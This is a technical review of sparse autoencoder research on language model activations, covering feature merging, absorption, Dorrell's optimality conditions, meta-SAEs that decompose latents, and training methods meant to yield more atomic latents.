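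The merged latent takes up a place in the dictionary that the SAE could use for something else. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and one place is free. A feature of strength 1 with no latent adds 1 to the squared error each time it occurs. Giving it a latent replaces that error with a penalty of 0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.9 per occurrence. A "blue square" latent lowers the loss by only 0.1 × 0.59, or 0.059, each time a blue square occurs. Merging is therefore the better use of the place if blue squares are more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature.

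This would explain how a dictionary can have many versions of a common concept and none of a rarer one. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary fits this explanation, since it has many latents for San Francisco but none for some London boroughs. But we would also expect this if the network itself has many San Francisco features and each of them occurs more often than the missing boroughs do.

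Merging improves sparsity only if the separate latents stop firing, so the encoder has to turn them off when both features are present. A single encoder layer can do this. For example, if *b* and *s* are the strengths of "blue" and "square", three latents can compute *b* − *s*, *s* − *b* and *b* + *s* − 1, with negative results set to zero. Blue alone activates only the first, square alone only the second, and a blue square only the third.

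The scheme works less well when the strengths vary. For a blue square with *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the first and third latents both fire at 0.5, so two latents are active again. The SAE could reduce this to one active latent by adding another for that mixture. A wide dictionary might therefore contain several latents for the same pair of features in different proportions.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports merging in a toy network with two hidden dimensions and data built from sets of features that occur together. Such a test depends on the researchers being right about which features are real. If two features nearly always appear together, it is about as reasonable to call their sum the real feature as it is to call either part real, so an SAE that finds the sum has arguably made no mistake.

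Merging can't explain everything in a large dictionary. Real activations probably contain dozens of features at once, and fully merging just four attributes with ten values each would take 10,000 latents. An SAE of practical size can merge only the most common combinations. Dorrell's result is for dictionaries of unlimited width, where this limit doesn't apply, but no real SAE is close to that wide.

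### When one feature implies another

A "blue square" latent needs an extra place in the dictionary, but if one feature occurs only when another does, the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty without adding latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls such features parent and child. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child.

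Suppose 100 tokens carry the parent feature and 30 of them also carry the child. If each feature has its own latent, which fires whenever the feature is present, there are 130 activations. The SAE can instead add the parent's direction to the child's latent and turn the parent's latent off on those 30 tokens. The parent's latent then fires 70 times and the child's 30 times, for a total of 100. The reconstruction is still perfect, because the child's latent now supplies both directions.

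The result is feature absorption. The parent's latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, and on most such words it is one, but it is silent on "short". From the activations alone the exception looks arbitrary. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss by letting a number δ stand for the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With $p_{11}$ as the share of inputs that have both features and $p_{10}$ as the share that have only the parent, the total activation is

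$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The total activation falls steadily as δ rises, provided the child feature sometimes occurs. The counts of 130 and 100 are the totals with no absorption and with complete absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent's, which many SAEs don't allow. If the direction must keep length 1, the child's latent has to fire at 1.41 to supply both features, and the total falls only to about 112. Complete absorption still gives the lowest total.

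Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. They then made the second feature occur only on inputs where the first did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE now turned off the first latent whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features. The other two latents were unaffected. Every feature was sparse and linear, and the dictionary was the right size, so having too few or too many latents can't explain the error.

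Absorption is often partial in less tidy data. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the child's latent could no longer supply exactly the right amount of the parent, and the parent's latent made up the difference. On an input with both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22, for a total of 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent turned off. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

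Limiting the number of active latents directly creates the same incentive. Using one latent where two would be needed allows another latent to be active, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK SAE, which applies its limit across a whole batch of inputs, on 12 features that included one parent-child pair, and it also absorbed the parent.

### Words that start with S

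The first letter of a word is a good test case because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt with several solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line about a new word. They recorded the residual stream at that word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off one direction in the activations. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's.

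No SAE had latents that matched the probes' accuracy. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones.

One latent in a layer 3 SAE fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. The same SAE has a separate latent for "short" and variants such as "SHORT". The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But this latent fires about five times as strongly as the first, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

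To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter fell. The "short" latent had a far larger effect than any other. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So on this word the model gets the letter from the latent's component along "starts with S", and the rest of the latent contributes little.

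This is some of the best evidence that SAEs can hide a broad feature that the network has. One direction identifies words that start with S across the vocabulary, and the model relies on it even for "short", where the SAE's S latent does not activate. However, Chanin and colleagues trained the probe to find a single direction, and a probe might find a usable one even if the network stored the letter in some other way. The second test makes this less likely for "short", because it shows that the model's answer depends on that direction.

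To measure how common absorption is, they applied the same idea to whole SAEs:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best detects a given letter.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each word, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each active latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

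The effect in the last step is the change in the correct letter's score relative to the average score for the wrong letters. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. These also included SAEs they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and TopK training.

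The absorption rate was higher in the wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The effect of L0 follows from the arithmetic above, since a stronger push for sparsity increases the benefit of absorption. Width probably matters because a larger dictionary has room for more latents that respond to a single word, and each of these can absorb a letter. The comparison covers only two widths, so it shows that absorption rises with dictionary size but not how quickly. The rate also varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the size or the sparsity is not enough to remove absorption, although other researchers attribute some SAE errors to a badly chosen sparsity level.

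These rates are probably too low. The rule misses cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent fires weakly instead of staying silent. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the original word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) drops the intervention, so its metric can run at any layer, but it no longer checks that the model uses what the absorbing latent supplies. The metric counts a case as full absorption if the main latents are off and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation along the probe's direction, and it gives partial cases a fractional score.

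Absorption causes practical problems. Someone who monitors a model for deception by watching one "deception" latent could miss the cases where a narrower latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model gives by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones. Even when it worked well on average, it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others.

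Ordinary splitting is less troublesome than absorption. One layer 0 SAE has separate latents for words that start with a lower-case "l" and words that start with a capital "L". Together they detect the letter much better than either does alone, and anyone who looks for them can find both. With absorption, the cases that the main latent misses are scattered over many latents that seem to be about something else.

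### A condition that optimal latents must meet

Dorrell derives splitting and absorption from one general result. It concerns dictionary learning in its ideal form, in which the activations on each input can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss any further, which restricts how any two latents can behave. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the activations of a parent and a child latent, and θ the angle between their decoder directions. Provided that both are off on at least one token, as was always the case in Dorrell's data, the pair must satisfy

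$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{largest } z_c \text{ on tokens where } z_p = 0}{\text{average } z_c \text{ over all tokens}}$$

The inequality compares the reduction in training loss from a small step towards absorption with the increase it causes. The step slightly lowers the parent's activation wherever the child fires and tilts the child's decoder direction towards the parent's to compensate. The reduction is larger when the child is more active on average. If the two directions already overlap, the tilt lengthens the child's direction, which offsets part of the reduction.

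The drawback comes from tokens on which the child fires and the parent is off, because the step would push the parent's activation below zero, which is not allowed. In the type of change that Dorrell considers, the parent's activation has to rise by a constant amount on every token to prevent this. The size of the rise depends on the child's largest activation on tokens where the parent is off.

All labradors are dogs, so a latent for "labrador" never fires while a latent for "dog" is off, and the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. The inequality then holds only if cos θ is 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that fires only while another latent with a different direction is firing.

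A dictionary can avoid having its "dog" and "labrador" latents active together in two ways. It can drop the "dog" latent and have one latent for each breed, which is splitting. Or it can keep the "dog" latent but turn it off for labradors, which is absorption. Because both make the latents mutually exclusive, Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "dog not covered by any breed latent".

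If a dictionary has a latent for the parent feature "dog" but none for its child "labrador", the "dog" latent's direction must lean towards the "labrador" direction, by Dorrell's companion result for reconstruction errors. A broad latent in a small dictionary may therefore be a slightly distorted version of the network's broad feature.

### Checks on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The test used about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the same kind of text that the SAE was trained on, and covered the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of those tokens. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, still with no violations. Dorrell also tested some larger sets of up to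 100 latents, which have to satisfy a stricter joint condition, and found no violations.

This agrees with the theory, but the pairwise test is easy to pass. If a child latent fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens, its average is 0.01, so a single token on which it fires at full strength while the parent is off gives a ratio of 100. The test requires a ratio of only 1 for two latents at right angles. The frequency cut-off also excludes most latents that respond to one uncommon word, and the absorbing latents in the first-letter experiments were typically of this kind.

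The violations on unfamiliar data show that the test can fail. Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers of GPT-2 and to other kinds of text. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. In French and German, the parents were latents that respond to foreign phrases in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". Such a latent fires nearly all the time on a page of French. The children were ordinary grammar latents, including one for words like "as" and "like", and there they fired only while the parent was on. In English they almost always fire without it, and one did so in 2,115 of its 2,129 activations.

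In English prose, the parent latent responds to stray spaces and the child to islands and beaches, and the two never fire together. On Python code, the parent fires on indentation and the child fires only inside nested indentation. This hierarchy is very unlikely to play a role in the network itself. It appears because the SAE is working on text it was not trained for.

The results for other layers are less regular. Dorrell found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Most of those at layer 6 involve one parent latent, which fires there on every token near the start of a passage. By layer 10 the SAE reconstructs the activations worse than a constant vector would, so the low count there is little evidence of a good fit. Violations seem to become more common as the data move away from the training data, but their number is only a rough guide to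 that distance.

Dorrell acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a set of latents can satisfy it without being optimal. In the toy experiment where the child sometimes occurred alone, separate latents for the true features would have easily passed the pairwise test, but the SAE still learned partial absorption. Dorrell also acknowledges that the theory describes ideal dictionary learning, not any particular encoder. A real SAE has to compute its activations from the input in one step, which can stop it from reaching the ideal solution. The TopK results of Chanin and colleagues suggest that the problem isn't confined to the ideal case, but they don't show that this exact condition holds for every type of SAE.

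### Splitting in a network that has broad features

Suppose a network has a feature for dogs in general and others for particular breeds. The theory predicts that an SAE with enough latents will still split "dog" into breeds, or leave gaps in it. A network with only breed features would produce similar latents, so we can't infer from splitting alone whether a network has broad features.

The effects of narrow latents on the model's output don't show whether the network itself uses narrow features. For example, the base64 latents for letters and digits support different predictions, which is good evidence that the network treats the two cases differently. But it could do so with a separate feature for each case, or with one feature for base64 and another for digits that add up to the same effect. Training an SAE for sparsity favours merging the second pair into a single latent, which would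 change the predictions in the same way.

Evidence for a broad feature has to come from a method that doesn't favour few active latents, as SAE training does. The probes for first letters met this condition, but they needed labelled examples of a property that the researchers had already thought of, whereas SAEs are appealing because they can find features nobody has thought to look for. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might be detectable in the SAE itself. In their toy experiments, the parent's encoder direction had a negative component along the child's feature, while its decoder direction did not. Researchers might use this mismatch to recover the hierarchy, although an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. They could also change the loss so that broad latents have to reconstruct the input without the narrow ones, as nested dictionaries do.

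## Can a latent be broken into smaller parts?

A latent for "Einstein" might represent a single feature, or it might be a sum of features such as "scientist", "German" and "famous person". To find out, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. They argue that if the meta-SAE can rebuild latents from a few simpler parts, the latents are not atomic. Much of the detail comes from an earlier blog post by members of the same team, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024).

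### A dictionary for the dictionary

An SAE with 49,152 latents has 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE treats each one as a training example, so its training uses no text at all. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary SAE on a network's activations and freeze it.
2. Collect its decoder directions.
3. Train a much smaller SAE to rebuild each direction from a few entries of a new dictionary, called meta-latents.
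4. For each original latent, read off which meta-latents are active and how strongly.

The result approximates the direction of latent *j* by a short sum:

$$\mathbf{d}_j \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_k a_{jk}\,\mathbf{m}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_k$ is the direction of meta-latent *k*, $a_{jk}$ is its activation on latent *j*, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Nearly all the $a_{jk}$ are zero.

Leask and colleagues used the 49,152-latent SAE from their GPT-2 Small series. Their meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, and a batch TopK rule keeps an average of four active per latent. Because 49,152 examples is very little data for an SAE, they trained on them for 2,000 passes. Each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average, so it has to capture something that many latents share. The dictionary has to be small because, as Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues point out, a meta-SAE with as many entries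 as the original would just learn the same latents again.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the meta-latents. They first had it explain each ordinary latent from the text that activates it. Then, for each meta-latent, they gave it the explanations and top examples for all the latents on which that meta-latent is active, and asked what those latents had in common.

### Einstein, rugby and Android

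Six meta-latents are active on the Einstein latent:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words that start with a capital E | 0.19 |

Most of these parts make sense, but electricity is an odd match for a physicist known for relativity. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues note that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts. A dictionary of 2,304 entries may have no closer match. The capital E shows that the latent has to capture spelling as well as meaning.

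The rugby latent breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, activities and actions in general, words that start with R, and references to Ireland. The Android latent breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Ireland and the Californian cities make sense as associations, because Ireland is a strong rugby country and Google, which develops Android, is based in California. But Ireland isn't part of the meaning of "rugby" in the way that "square" is part of the meaning of "blue square".

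Some parts may relate more to the next word than to the current one. One latent fires on phrases such as "parted ways" and "parted company". Its strongest meta-latent is about ending or stopping, another is about parts, portions and pieces, and a third is about crossings and boundaries. The researchers think the third probably helps predict "way" and similar words such as "path" and "road".

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues say their examples are slightly cherry-picked, but even these include a latent for democratic principles and social equality with parts that are hard to make sense of, such as "themes of personal development" and "conjunctions of phrases related to emotions". The most common meta-latent is active on 2% of all latents and has no clear meaning. The researchers suggest it might be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain badly.

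### How good are the decompositions?

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If the directions were random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best four out of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5% of the variance. Training the meta-latents would raise this figure, but it would stay far below 55%. So the latents of a large SAE share a lot of structure, and a modest number of directions captures much of it.

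The decomposition leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, though. A vector that explains 55% of another's squared length has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with it. In the stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues counted two latents as similar only if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, so a typical decomposition would only just count as similar to the latent it reconstructs. The decomposition of the Einstein latent may explain less than average. If its six meta-latents had length one and were at right angles to each other, they would account for about 37% of the squared length of the latent's direction, although overlap between them could change this figure.

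The remainder could matter a great deal. A latent for Max Planck, another famous German physicist, might have nearly the same parts as Einstein's, with the letter P in place of E. Any other difference between the two men would have to be in the remainder, which the meta-SAE discards. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues accept that Einstein is "greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and say the remainder might be something unique to him or might itself be decomposable.

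To check the labels, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the labels are informative, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong options came from randomly chosen latents. Even a rough decomposition could be enough to distinguish Einstein from a comma. A harder test would include similar latents from the same SAE among the wrong options, such as the Edison latent, which has a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the Einstein latent.

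The test was also made easier by how the labels were written. GPT-4o-mini's prompt for explaining a meta-latent covered all the latents on which that meta-latent is active, including the one it later had to identify. The effect is probably small with about 85 latents per meta-latent, but it would be larger for meta-latents that are active on only a few.

### Are meta-latents the latents of a smaller SAE?

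Many meta-latents have a close match in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, even when they have none in the 49,152-latent SAE they came from. For the Einstein latent, the closest matches in the smaller SAE are about science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy, much like its meta-latents. The smaller SAE's latents are sometimes narrower. Its astronomy latent fires mostly on the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, while the corresponding meta-latent also covers black holes, astronauts and *Star Wars*.

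Leask and colleagues tested the resemblance by replacing every decoder direction in the meta-SAE with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. In the blog version of this test, the replacements came from four SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents, and the baseline used random directions. Together, the four SAEs provided five candidates for every meta-latent, which made a good replacement easier to find. Still, the result supports the idea from the stitching experiments that many latents in a large SAE are roughly sums of latents from smaller ones.

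The meta-SAE and the 3,072-latent SAE have similar latents, but they can group the large SAE's latents quite differently. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues linked two latents of the large SAE if they shared a meta-latent. They then made an equal number of links between latents that were close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only 28.92% of the links matched, though this is far above chance because only a small fraction of all pairs are linked.

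In another experiment, the team trained one meta-SAE on the decoders of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together, to see what happens when a latent splits. A latent for "talk" in the 24,576-latent SAE has one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it splits into seven latents. Most of these keep the "talking" meta-latent and add others, such as "verbs in the imperative" for "Talk" at the start of a sentence, or "let's" and "regarding a topic" for "let's talk about". The latent for "talking point" and "talking head" also has a meta-latent for profanity, for no obvious reason.

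The researchers suspect that the setup is largely why splitting appears to work by adding parts to a common core. A latent that appears in several of the eight SAEs also appears several times in the meta-SAE's training data, so training favors giving it its own meta-latent. We would therefore expect latents from small SAEs to look simple here even if they were not.

### Moving Tokyo to France

An interpretable decomposition is not necessarily one that the network uses, partly because many directions are interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares separately trained SAEs and finds that latents with no counterpart in the other SAE are often quite interpretable too. The meta-SAE and the 3,072-latent SAE also give two sensible lists of parts for the Einstein latent, which differ in their details.

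Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tried once, in what they call an informal case study, to check how the network uses the parts. The large SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When they turned off the Tokyo latent and set the Paris latent to its usual strength, GPT-2 tended to complete sentences about Tokyo with "France", "French", "Europe" and "Euro". They then added meta-latents to the Tokyo latent and removed others from it, to see if they could change only some of these facts.

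Editing meta-latents could change GPT-2's predictions about Tokyo to some extent. One edit removed the meta-latents for cities, for names that start with T and for references to Japan, and added one for features of Romance languages, such as accents. GPT-2 then preferred French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still placed the city in Japan and in Asia. Adding a meta-latent for French place names instead of the one for Romance languages changed all four facts.

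Some edits, however, had effects that did not match the meta-latents' labels. Removing the meta-latent labelled "references to Japan" did not change the country the model gave for Tokyo. Adding one for "-us" substrings changed the country to France but did not change the continent to Europe, and the researchers say they have no satisfactory explanation. They also searched all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents and found only four of the 15 possible patterns of change, including the complete swap that the ordinary latents had already achieved. With so many combinations to try, a few partial edits could turn up even if the labels were poor descriptions of what the meta-latents do.

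### Composites and things with attributes

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues use sparsity to explain why the Einstein direction might contain a "German" component. In their account, text about Einstein always involves physics and Germany too, so building those directions into the Einstein latent lets the SAE activate fewer latents, as composition and absorption do. The network would then have separate features that the SAE has merged.

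But the network itself might build Einstein's direction that way. To complete "Einstein was born in", a later layer needs the information that he was German, and the easiest way to provide it is to include some of the "German" direction in his vector. The overlap would then come from the network, and "Einstein" could be a single feature that includes its attributes, but the decoder direction looks the same whether or not this is true.

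In principle, one could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the parts vary independently. If the network combines separate features, the "German" component might be strong in a passage about Einstein's childhood and weak in one about his years at Princeton. If it has one Einstein feature, the components should rise and fall together. A meta-SAE can't detect this difference because it uses only the decoder directions, which are the same for every input.

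Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues describe a similar choice in the philosophy of concepts. According to the containment model, a complex concept has simpler concepts as parts. According to the inferential model, it is only related to them in a special way, such as by a disposition to infer one from the other. They sympathise with the containment model when they call some latents more atomic than others, but they don't commit to either model. They suggest that if the inferential model fits better, latents may form a network of mutual relations with no bottom level of parts.

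We can't tell from the geometry which latents are the parts, either. The weekday latent in a small SAE is close to the average of the latents for individual days in a large one. We could describe "Monday" as "weekday" plus a remainder, or equally "weekday" as a combination of the seven days. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that meta-latents may not be more basic than ordinary latents, and that "Einstein" is arguably more fine-grained than "man".

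A commenter on the post also objected that one could probably train a small, somewhat lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE, as long as ignoring rare properties added little to its error. Finding a decomposition would then be little evidence about whether the original latents were atomic. A member of the team replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but added that such an SAE might be neither possible nor desirable. The exchange leaves open whether canonical features must be geometrically unrelated. If they must be, the meta-SAE results are strong evidence against SAE latents being canonical, but the evidence is much weaker if related features can have overlapping directions, as one might expect of "Einstein" and "Edison".

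Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoders of ordinary batch TopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. The first latents of a Matryoshka SAE have to reconstruct the input without help from the rest, which reduces the incentive to merge features. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the original SAE. For the largest SAEs, with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for the ordinary SAE and 42% for the Matryoshka one. The figure rose with dictionary size for the ordinary SAEs but stayed roughly constant for the Matryoshka SAEs.

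So the training objective causes some of the shared structure, and more of it in larger dictionaries. But most of it remains in Matryoshka SAEs, whose objective was meant to prevent merging. Either Matryoshka SAEs still merge many features, or much of what a meta-SAE finds isn't merging.

### The meta-SAE has a size too

Researchers have to choose the number of meta-latents, just as they choose the number of latents. The team picked 2,304 based on reconstruction and interpretability in limited experiments. A larger number would give narrower meta-latents, up to the point where the meta-SAE copies the original dictionary, and a smaller number broader ones. So even if the original latents are not atomic, the meta-SAE doesn't provide a canonical list to replace them.

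A meta-SAE has the same bias towards merging as an ordinary SAE, so it might learn one meta-latent for "famous scientist" instead of separate ones for "famous" and "scientist". Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that meta-SAEs may learn common "compositions of these compositions". They consider it plausible that meta-latents are more atomic than the latents of the SAE they came from, but they would not be surprised if ordinary SAEs of the same width did just as well. They also do not expect a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the previous one, to reach ever more basic units.

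Meta-latents also depend on the size of the original SAE. An ordinary SAE trains on activations, so common concepts influence it more, whereas a meta-SAE counts every latent once, however often it fires. One commenter predicted that a meta-SAE would therefore represent common concepts less precisely, and rare ones more precisely, than an ordinary SAE of the same size. A member of the team replied that this was plausible, and that concepts which split into many latents should also gain influence, because a meta-latent for such a concept helps to rebuild all of those latents. As a partial remedy, the commenter suggested sampling each latent in proportion to its average activation on text.

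### Training latents that resist decomposition

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the diagnosis into a training method. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every latent that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the penalty for latent *i* is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

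and the main SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

where *n* is the number of latents and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length one, it is about 0.64 when 45% of the squared length is left over and about 0.37 when the meta-SAE rebuilds nothing.

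Training alternates between the two SAEs. The main SAE trains for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps on the new directions. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes an older alternative that needs no meta-SAE. It directly penalises high cosine similarity between pairs of latents to reduce absorption and composition.

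Levinson's main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE, 64 of them active per token on average, and 1,800 meta-latents. A "solo" SAE, identical but without the meta-SAE and its penalty, served as the baseline. Of nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$, the best was 0.3 and 1.0:

| | Solo | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Average co-occurrence of latents | baseline | 7.5% lower |
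| Interpretability score | 0.230 | 0.248 (7.6% higher) |
| Squared reconstruction error | baseline | 9.3% higher |
| Rise in the language model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The last row gives the increase in GPT-2's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A milder penalty reduced co-occurrence by 3.5% and raised the reconstruction error by only 1.8%. The strongest penalty increased co-occurrence. Levinson explains that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data. But a weaker penalty could do this too, and would then distort any features that really do overlap.

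Lower decomposability is not evidence of atomicity here, because the penalty trains the latents to be less decomposable. A latent can also reduce its penalty just by moving to a direction that this particular meta-SAE reconstructs poorly, and Levinson did not test other meta-dictionary sizes. The case for atomicity therefore depends on the two measures that were not part of the training loss.

Co-occurrence is a doubtful measure of atomicity. Levinson uses the phi coefficient, a correlation between whether one latent fires and whether another does, and averages its absolute value over all pairs. Suppose that 4% of tokens are about dogs and a quarter of those are about labradors. Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" would often fire together, with a phi of about 0.49. If the labrador latent absorbs "dog", the two never fire together and phi is about −0.02. Absorption would lower the average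 even though it makes the dictionary worse. For independent features, such as colour and shape, separate latents have a phi of zero, so a lower average could be a good sign in that case. We can't interpret the 7.5% without knowing which kind of pair is responsible.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The solo baseline averages 0.00227, but Levinson reports about 0.00215 for four other solo SAEs. If the measurements are comparable, the joint SAE is only about 2% below those four. That gap is still larger than the variation among the four, but much smaller than 7.5%.

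The interpretability score comes from a test called fuzzing. A language model reads a description of a latent and has to tell a real example from one in which random tokens replace the most active ones. A score of 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy. The improvement is equivalent to a rise in accuracy from about 61.5% to 62.4%. Levinson also paired each joint latent with its closest solo latent, and the joint one scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. With more than 20,000 pairs, this difference is small but statistically clear.

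The results for Gemma 2 9B, a larger model, are weaker, and Levinson calls them directional. Levinson did not train these SAEs to convergence, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. The setting that worked best on GPT-2 large raised the interpretability score by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 Gemma latents, and no other setting gave a clear improvement.

Levinson's case studies concern words with several meanings. In Gemma, the solo SAE has one latent for "cookies", while the joint SAE has one for the food and two for the kind that web browsers store. In GPT-2 large, a latent for "too" splits into one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too"). The joint latents are sometimes harder to describe than the solo latent they replace. The solo latent for "too" scores 0.727, while its two replacements score 0.681 and 0.174.

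These cases differ from Einstein's. The cookie latent fires on either of two unrelated things, whereas the Einstein latent supposedly contains several attributes at once. Separating the two meanings of "cookies" is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the method breaks up compounds like "famous German scientist". Levinson considers the objection that the new latents might only be narrower, not more atomic, and replies that if the splitting is real, one solo latent should fire together with several distinct joint latents, as happens in these examples. But we would expect the same pattern from ordinary feature splitting in a larger dictionary, so it doesn't show which of the two occurred.

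## Does splitting ever stop?

Dorrell shows that the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty does not limit splitting, even if the network has a fixed list of features and the dictionary is large enough to hold them all. With enough latents, one latent per data point is an optimal solution, whatever features the network has.

### One latent per data point

The argument applies the "blue square" merger to every input. When two latents with different directions are active on a data point, a single latent pointing along the sum of their contributions gives the same reconstruction with less total activation, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. So if spare latents are available, a dictionary that uses two latents on the same data point is never optimal.

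Giving each data point its own latent removes all such pairs, and the dictionary becomes in effect a list of training examples. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens could then have 500 million latents.

Like Dorrell's conditions on pairs of latents, this result describes ideal dictionary learning, not a real encoder. In a standard SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a data point only if such a boundary separates that point from all the others.

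### Shared rays and small residuals

Some data need far fewer latents than there are data points. The decoder adds a constant vector, the bias, to every reconstruction. Data points that lie in the same direction from the bias are on one ray and can share a latent, which fires more strongly for points further out. The number of latents needed then depends on the number of rays. If the penalty is very weak, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data.

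The L1 penalty can also outweigh the benefit of a new latent. Dorrell writes the weight of this penalty as 2λ. Suppose the current reconstruction misses a data point by a residual of length *r*, and we add a latent that points along the residual and fires at a small activation *a*. The squared error falls by about 2*ra* and the penalty rises by 2λ*a*, so the new latent lowers the loss only if *r* is greater than λ. Once a locally optimal dictionary has no residual longer than λ, no larger dictionary can do better. For the same reason, data points within λ of the bias need no latents.

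Dorrell checked this with data shaped like a two-dimensional cross. The best bias is at the centre, which leaves four rays, one for each arm. Only four of the 30 available latents became active. In another test, the data were single numbers, which can only be above or below the bias, and training used two of the ten available latents.

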